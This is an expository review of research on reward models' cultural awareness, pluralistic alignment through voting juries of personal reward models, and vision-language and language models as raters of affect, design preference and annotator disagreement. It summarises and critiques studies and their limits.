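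*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the culturally appropriate answer from four options. The 8,576 prompts covered ten languages and four areas: common knowledge, values, safety and use of language. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, chose correctly 76.5% of the time, where random guessing would score 25%. The best conventional reward model reached 73%. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest.

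The researchers then edited answers to see what the scores depended on. In one version they changed the cultural content, and in others they removed the name of the culture, translated the answer or rephrased it. The best reward models' scores changed most when the content changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits. A chatbot trained with a weak reward model could learn to mention Japan often without learning anything about Japanese customs.

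Training a small Qwen model to write out cultural criteria before judging raised its score on three languages from 63% to 79%. Another method reached 76% with the same training data, so much of the gain probably came from the data.

The test suits facts and customs better than values. It gives each prompt one right answer per culture, which makes sense for a question about what a Thai idiom means. But on a question about religion or family, many Thais will disagree with whatever answer the researchers label as Thai, so a reward model could score perfectly and still be wrong about what those people prefer.

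### One answer, or one for each country or person

Suppose two equally large countries differ over how a chatbot should respond to a loss. In the first, 70% of people want a religious answer and 30% a secular one, and in the second the shares are reversed. Country then explains 16% of the variation in preferences, which is within the range Wightman and colleagues found for most models.

| Policy | People who get the answer they want |
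|---|---|
| One of the two answers for everyone | 50% |
| The majority's answer in each country | 70% |
| Each person's own answer, if the developer knows it | 100% |

A reward model for each country would be a real improvement, even though 84% of the variation lies within countries. But it would also give 30% of people an answer that suits their neighbours rather than them. This stereotyping is the main objection to group models, and it does more harm when a developer infers the group from a user's language or name. For example, an atheist who writes in Hindi may not want a chatbot to assume they are religious.

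A compromise answer could mention both faith and the passage of time. The scores in the YouGov survey centre on "balanced", but this doesn't show that people want compromises, because someone who picked one traditional and one secular answer has the same average as someone who picked two balanced ones. Among Americans in PRISM, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, which is a reason to be cautious about choosing one model for everyone.

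Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting some people choose a model for everybody. When only men chose, Americans as a whole were less satisfied than when a representative sample of the same size chose. When only white people chose, people who weren't white were worse off, but a developer who looked only at the average would miss this because average satisfaction appeared to rise.

Personal reward models avoid stereotypes but need evidence about each person, and the existing datasets have not yet yielded much. A chatbot could ask users about a few important differences. That would not work for group decisions, such as how to moderate an online forum, because the same rules apply to everyone.

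### A jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes putting such decisions to a vote among personal reward models. A developer learns a few shared reward functions and a set of weights for each person, as in LoRe but with negative weights allowed. For each decision, a language model suggests several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, the developer recruits new people, asks them a few questions and fits only their weights. Their reward models join the jury pool so that the system keeps up with changes in society's values.

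Voting avoids comparing one person's units with another's, because doubling all of a juror's weights leaves their ranking unchanged. But it ignores how strongly people feel.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. The fitted reward models ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way the simulated people would have. Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, each with ten possible answers. The table identifies the answer that won most often by its number.

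| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

Plurality counts first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest. Copeland's method counts head-to-head victories, and Borda count, which standard reward models effectively use, is based on the whole ranking. All four rules produced the same winner in seven of the nine cases with jurors from a single century, but in only one of the three with a mixed jury. On gender equality and marriage, the 16th century's favourite won under plurality and instant runoff, while the 20th century's won under Copeland and Borda. The 16th-century jurors probably won under the first two rules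 because they agreed with one another most and voted as a bloc.

On gender equality, drawing a different random mixed jury also changed the winner at least a third of the time, whichever rule Freedman used.

Freedman also analyses how long jurors should serve. If a jury includes everyone recruited in the last ω rounds and the population's values move by at most δ per round, then

distance between jury and population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

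With δ = 0.1, a jury drawn from five rounds can be out of date by up to 0.2, while one drawn only from the latest round has no such error. But the five-round jury is five times as large, so it should more accurately represent the population it was drawn from.

The simulation demonstrates the method but doesn't show that it would work with real people. Freedman wrote the populations' values by hand and gave the system the correct six dimensions in advance. With real data, a developer would have to learn the dimensions, and new weights could not represent a concern that the original functions missed. If the fitted jurors differ as little as the personal scores in Eldagla and colleagues' study, they will vote almost identically, and the result will look like a consensus.

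Both datasets overrepresent some groups. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment's participants were supposed to match the AI users in each country, but the recruiters could not achieve this. In India, 69% of participants were men, 74% were under 35 and 82% had a degree. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, even to judge answers in Hindi or Italian.

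The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. Reweighting can't represent people who are missing from the data altogether, such as Indians who speak no English. Freedman warns that a vote can make unrepresentative decisions look democratically legitimate. A developer who uses a vote should therefore publish who was on the jury, who chose the questions and whether another voting rule would have changed the result.

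## Vision-language models as raters of affective qualities

Datasets that record who preferred what are expensive, and Kansei ratings are slow to collect, because people have to make every judgement. If 30 people rated each of 4,950 product shapes on three adjective scales, they would give 445,500 ratings. At 12.4 seconds per rating, the time Ahmad measured for car textures, collecting them would take more than 1,500 hours.

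Some researchers use AI models instead of people to evaluate products. *Application Potential of Large Language Models as Product User Experience Evaluation Tools* reports that language models made product evaluation 88% more efficient, but recommends that people still judge emotions and immediate experiences.

### Making a scale by subtraction

Design software increasingly lets users ask for a "more elegant" chair, and it usually scores elegance with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) at the Honda Research Institute Europe tested whether six such models rank objects in the same order.

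The researchers used 4,950 three-dimensional shapes from ten categories, including chairs, lamps, jars and cars. They gave every shape the same matte grey surface, so that colour and material couldn't influence the scores, and rendered it from eight angles. Each model converts a picture or a word into an embedding, a list of 640 to 2,048 numbers. Training makes the embedding of a picture similar to that of matching text. The researchers averaged the eight embeddings of each shape and scaled the resulting vector to a length of 1.

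To make a scale, they subtracted the embedding of one adjective from that of its opposite:

d = (t<sub>elegant</sub> − t<sub>messy</sub>) / |t<sub>elegant</sub> − t<sub>messy</sub>|

score = e · d

Here, t is the embedding of an adjective and e is the embedding of the object. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The table shows an invented example with only two numbers per embedding.

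| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| "elegant" | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| "messy" | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Chair A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chair B | 0.96 | 0.28 |

Subtracting the vector for "messy" from the vector for "elegant" gives (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after scaling to a length of 1. Chair A then scores 0.6 and chair B scores 0.28, so A is rated more elegant. With "elegant" alone, also scaled to a length of 1, A would score 0.97 and B 0.99. The order reverses because the first number in the vector, which has nothing to do with elegance, outweighs the second. Subtraction removes whatever the two adjectives have in common, which in this example is the first number.

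Like questionnaires with opposed adjectives, the method can't distinguish a lamp that looks both decorative and practical from one that looks neither. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) avoid opposites by embedding the description of an extreme example, such as a very sweet food. They found this highly effective after fine-tuning the language model for it.

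### How closely six models agreed

A score of 0.2 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.2 from another, so Bux and colleagues compared only how the models ordered the objects. They averaged the rank correlations for all 15 pairs of models. The last column gives the results with one adjective instead of two.

| Type of scale | Examples | Mean agreement | With a single adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
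| Geometric | tall–short, boxy–curvy | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Affective | modern–traditional, luxurious–cheap | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Irrelevant | loud–quiet, sweet–sour | 0.14 | 0.21 |

With single adjectives, the models agreed almost as much about irrelevant qualities as about affective ones, so the scores contained little information about the adjective.

Bux and colleagues conclude that the models agree on affective qualities almost as consistently as on geometric ones. But average agreement of 0.44 is low for geometric qualities. People would rarely disagree about which of two tables is taller for its width, so the method probably measures even simple qualities poorly. Correcting for differences between camera angles raises the averages only to 0.55 for geometric scales and 0.46 for affective ones. The 3D files contain each object's true proportions, so researchers could check the geometric rankings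 without human raters.

Agreement also varied widely by product and by word pair. On the three affective scales used for every category, it ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. On luxurious–cheap, it was 0.47 for jars and 0.10 for bookshelves. Agreement across categories was highest on minimalist–ornate (0.53), while on natural–artificial it was no higher than on the irrelevant scales (0.14). Some of the low agreement may come from the grey surfaces, since a bookshelf's wood and finish probably affect how luxurious and natural it looks more than its shape does.

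The models tended to agree when the objects in a category differed a lot along the scale. If 500 bookshelves look about equally elegant, small rating errors will determine their order. Human raters face the same difficulty, for example with the coherence scores in HelpSteer2. Scales written for one product, such as plush–rigid for sofas, also produced more agreement on that product (0.35) than on others (0.28). We would expect this if an adjective's meaning changes with the object.

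Bux and colleagues propose that design software should let users adjust a quality only for products on which the models agree about that quality clearly more than they do about irrelevant ones. Users could then make a jar more luxurious, for example, but could not do the same for a bookshelf.

This rule protects users from the quirks of a single model, but not from mistakes that all the models share. The researchers did not compare any of the rankings with people's judgements, and they warn that agreement between models doesn't imply agreement with people. All six models learned from pictures and text, much of it from the web. If sellers often describe ornate jars as luxurious, the models could all rate ornate jars as luxurious while many buyers find them tacky. People have already compared Toyota's 80 wheel images on words such as "elegant" and "luxury", so a researcher could inexpensively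 score the same images with each model and check whether the rankings match people's choices.

High agreement between models can also hide a faulty scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate about 6,000 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, then applied the Rasch model, as the Leeds researchers did with chocolates. The language models ranked the comments much as people had (a correlation of 0.92). They agreed strongly with one another on the question about violence (0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but the five steps of that question's scale did not work in order. Ahmad found the same fault in many human ratings of textures.

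### Comparing models with people

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models' ratings of images with people's. It used three sets of images that people had already rated for feelings such as fear, disgust and happiness, with 39 to 70 raters per image. The researchers asked seven models how strongly each image would make an average person feel each emotion. They asked each model every question 50 times and averaged the answers.

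| Image set | Images | Mean correlation with people, all scales | Mean correlation, arousal | Best model, all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAI-GAI (AI-generated images) | 480 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| NAPS (photographs) | 504 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| IAPS (photographs) | 692 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the best model on all three sets and did better than its predecessor, so the averages probably understate what current models can do.

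Even perfect predictions of people's underlying reactions would not correlate perfectly with a limited sample of ratings. On LAI-GAI, the averages from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.93 across all scales, not far above the best model's 0.84. For arousal (how stimulated or agitated people feel), the halves correlated at only 0.69. Noise in the human ratings therefore explains part of the models' weakness on arousal, but Gemini 3 Flash's correlation was much lower still, at 0.39.

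Models have the same weakness with text. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* compared models' ratings of English words with people's and found correlations above 0.82 for how concrete a word is but below 0.45 for arousal. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that four language models' ratings of sentences correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for pleasantness and 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal. Arousal resembles Osgood's activity dimension, on which cultures also agreed less consistently than on evaluation. If the weakness extends to products, models may be better at judging whether a car looks pleasant than whether it looks exciting.

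### Right order, wrong level

The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would react. Correlations can't show this because they don't depend on the overall level of the ratings. In Nowicki and colleagues' study, the average error was 0.93 points on LAI-GAI's seven-point scales and 1.29 points on IAPS's nine-point scales.

This looks like a response style, and changing the instructions can shift it. When the researchers told Google's Gemma 3 to use the top of the scale sparingly, its average error on IAPS fell from 1.41 to 1.17. The same instruction raised a small Qwen model's error from 1.34 to 1.40. Neither model's correlation with people's ratings changed by more than about 0.01. A developer who needs only a ranking can mostly ignore the problem. One who wants to discard every image above a certain level of fear should first have people rate some of the images, then use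 those ratings to adjust the model's scale.

Nowicki and colleagues also tried to predict individual people's ratings by giving two models each person's age, gender and country, along with their mood before seeing the image. The effects were small and inconsistent, and sometimes went in opposite directions for the two models. Giving the models only age, gender and country generally made the predictions worse.

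The researchers treat this as a pilot, since it covers one image set and two models. It also doesn't show why the background information didn't help. The models may have relied on stereotypes, or a person's age and country may reveal little about how frightening they find a snake. To find out, researchers could fit an ordinary regression to the human ratings and measure how much they vary with the background information.

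### Predicting which design people prefer

Models seem to do worse at predicting which design people prefer. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 real tests in which organisations had shown people alternative designs, mostly for websites and apps. The tests included 78 choices and 2,073 people. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same images and a description of the participants, and asked it to simulate their answers.

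The simulation picked the same favourite as people in 53% of the choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two designs. The newer GPT-5.2 reached 65%, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over GPT-4.1. Describing participants in more detail made little difference.

GPT-4.1 also spread its simulated votes more evenly than people did. On average, the difference was about as large as if GPT-4.1 had split 65–35 between two designs when people split 72–28. A designer who relied on the simulation would often underestimate how clearly people preferred one version.

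All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such tests with human participants, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The task was also harder than Nowicki's, because two versions of a menu differ far less than a photograph of a wound and one of a puppy. To separate the effect of the question from that of the images, researchers could ask models both how modern each menu looks and which one people prefer.

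### Kansei words and patterns from models

Models can also help researchers collect adjectives at the start of a Kansei study. Bux and colleagues took words from earlier studies, had a language model suggest more words and an opposite for each, and then reviewed the results themselves. They followed a method by Alcaide-Marzal and Diego-Mas (2025). The model-generated words in that work only partly overlapped with those from conventional studies but, according to Bux and colleagues, produced an equivalent semantic space. Different words can cover the same meanings, so a study that includes "graceful" may not need "elegant". But a model may still miss a word that matters to only a few buyers.

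In *Comparison of suitability evaluation of sensory expression using Large Language Models*, Koike, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o judge how well words suit sights, sounds and smells. They concluded that it could replace human judgements for some senses. In *Facilitation of Kansei Engineering Design Process With LLM Multi-Agent Discussion*, Ishihara, Ishihara and Ishihara (2024) trained a language model on the results of Kansei studies, then used it to simulate a discussion between experts about a milk carton. Such a discussion may produce useful ideas, but it can't provide new evidence about what buyers feel.

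*Generation of Clothing Patterns Based on Impressions Using Stable Diffusion* (Ja, Shiohara and colleagues, 2025) uses Kansei scales to control an image generator. It starts with 3,098 floral patterns and people's ratings of them on ten words, such as "cute", "cheerful" and "complex". A small neural network turns the ten ratings into 768 numbers, which take the place of a word in the generator's prompt. A user can therefore ask for a pattern that is very cheerful but only slightly cute. These ratings are set before the image is generated, whereas a reward model scores an image afterwards.

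To test the system, the researchers gave it the ratings of existing patterns and had 30 people rate both the originals and the new patterns. The ratings correlated at 0.51 to 0.55 on average, depending on the prompt. The correlation would probably be lower for typical patterns, because the researchers chose originals with the highest, middle and lowest scores. Only 33% of the floral patterns they checked were usable, and they removed unusable ones before the test. With a more varied set, 14% were usable.

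Ja and colleagues blame the small dataset. A vision-language model could label a larger one cheaply, but the generator would then learn what that model rates as cute, including its mistakes, as happened with the android's happy faces and the emotion recogniser.

### What happens to disagreement

The plain and floral milk cartons had the same average rating for elegance because opposite tastes cancelled out. A vision-language model that predicted averages perfectly would correlate extremely well with average human ratings, but it would rate both cartons the same. A reward model trained on those ratings could not learn that the floral pattern matters to anyone. Adding personal weights wouldn't help, because the data wouldn't show any differences between people.

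Asking the model the same question 50 times doesn't solve this. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, so they resemble repeated answers from one inconsistent person more than answers from 50 people. Nowicki and colleagues used the spread of the model's answers as a rough substitute for differences between raters, but left a systematic comparison with the spread of human answers for later work.

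Inoshita and colleagues tested whether language models' emotion labels vary more on comments that divide people. They used 2,000 Reddit comments, each of which three to five people had labelled with emotions such as gratitude, annoyance or approval. Four language models labelled each comment 40 times. The correlations between the variation in the models' labels and people's disagreement were only 0.20 to 0.24. An older and much smaller model, trained on people's labels for such comments, reached 0.47. The language models' labels also matched people's least well where people disagreed most. Adjusting the models' answers afterwards reduced the overall mismatch by at most 14%.

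Training models to reason may make this worse. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained with rewards for checkable answers were worse at predicting disagreement on items where people's labels varied a lot. This makes sense if the training teaches them to look for one correct answer.

Using several different models is more promising. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reanalysed 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models disagreed more on texts that divided people (0.250 on average, where 0 means all the models agree) than on texts that people agreed about (0.075). The other studies showed a similar difference. The models can therefore help to find contested items, but their answers don't show who would take which side or whether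 the same people would side together again.

A developer who replaces raters with models should at least report results separately for contested items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that the share of items with low human consensus ranged from 3% to 50% across three benchmarks for AI judges. On a benchmark with few contested items, a model that is accurate on easy items can earn a high overall score and still be useless for predicting taste. The developer could also use disagreement between models to choose a few hundred contested items, then pay the same group of people to judge every item, including some items twice.
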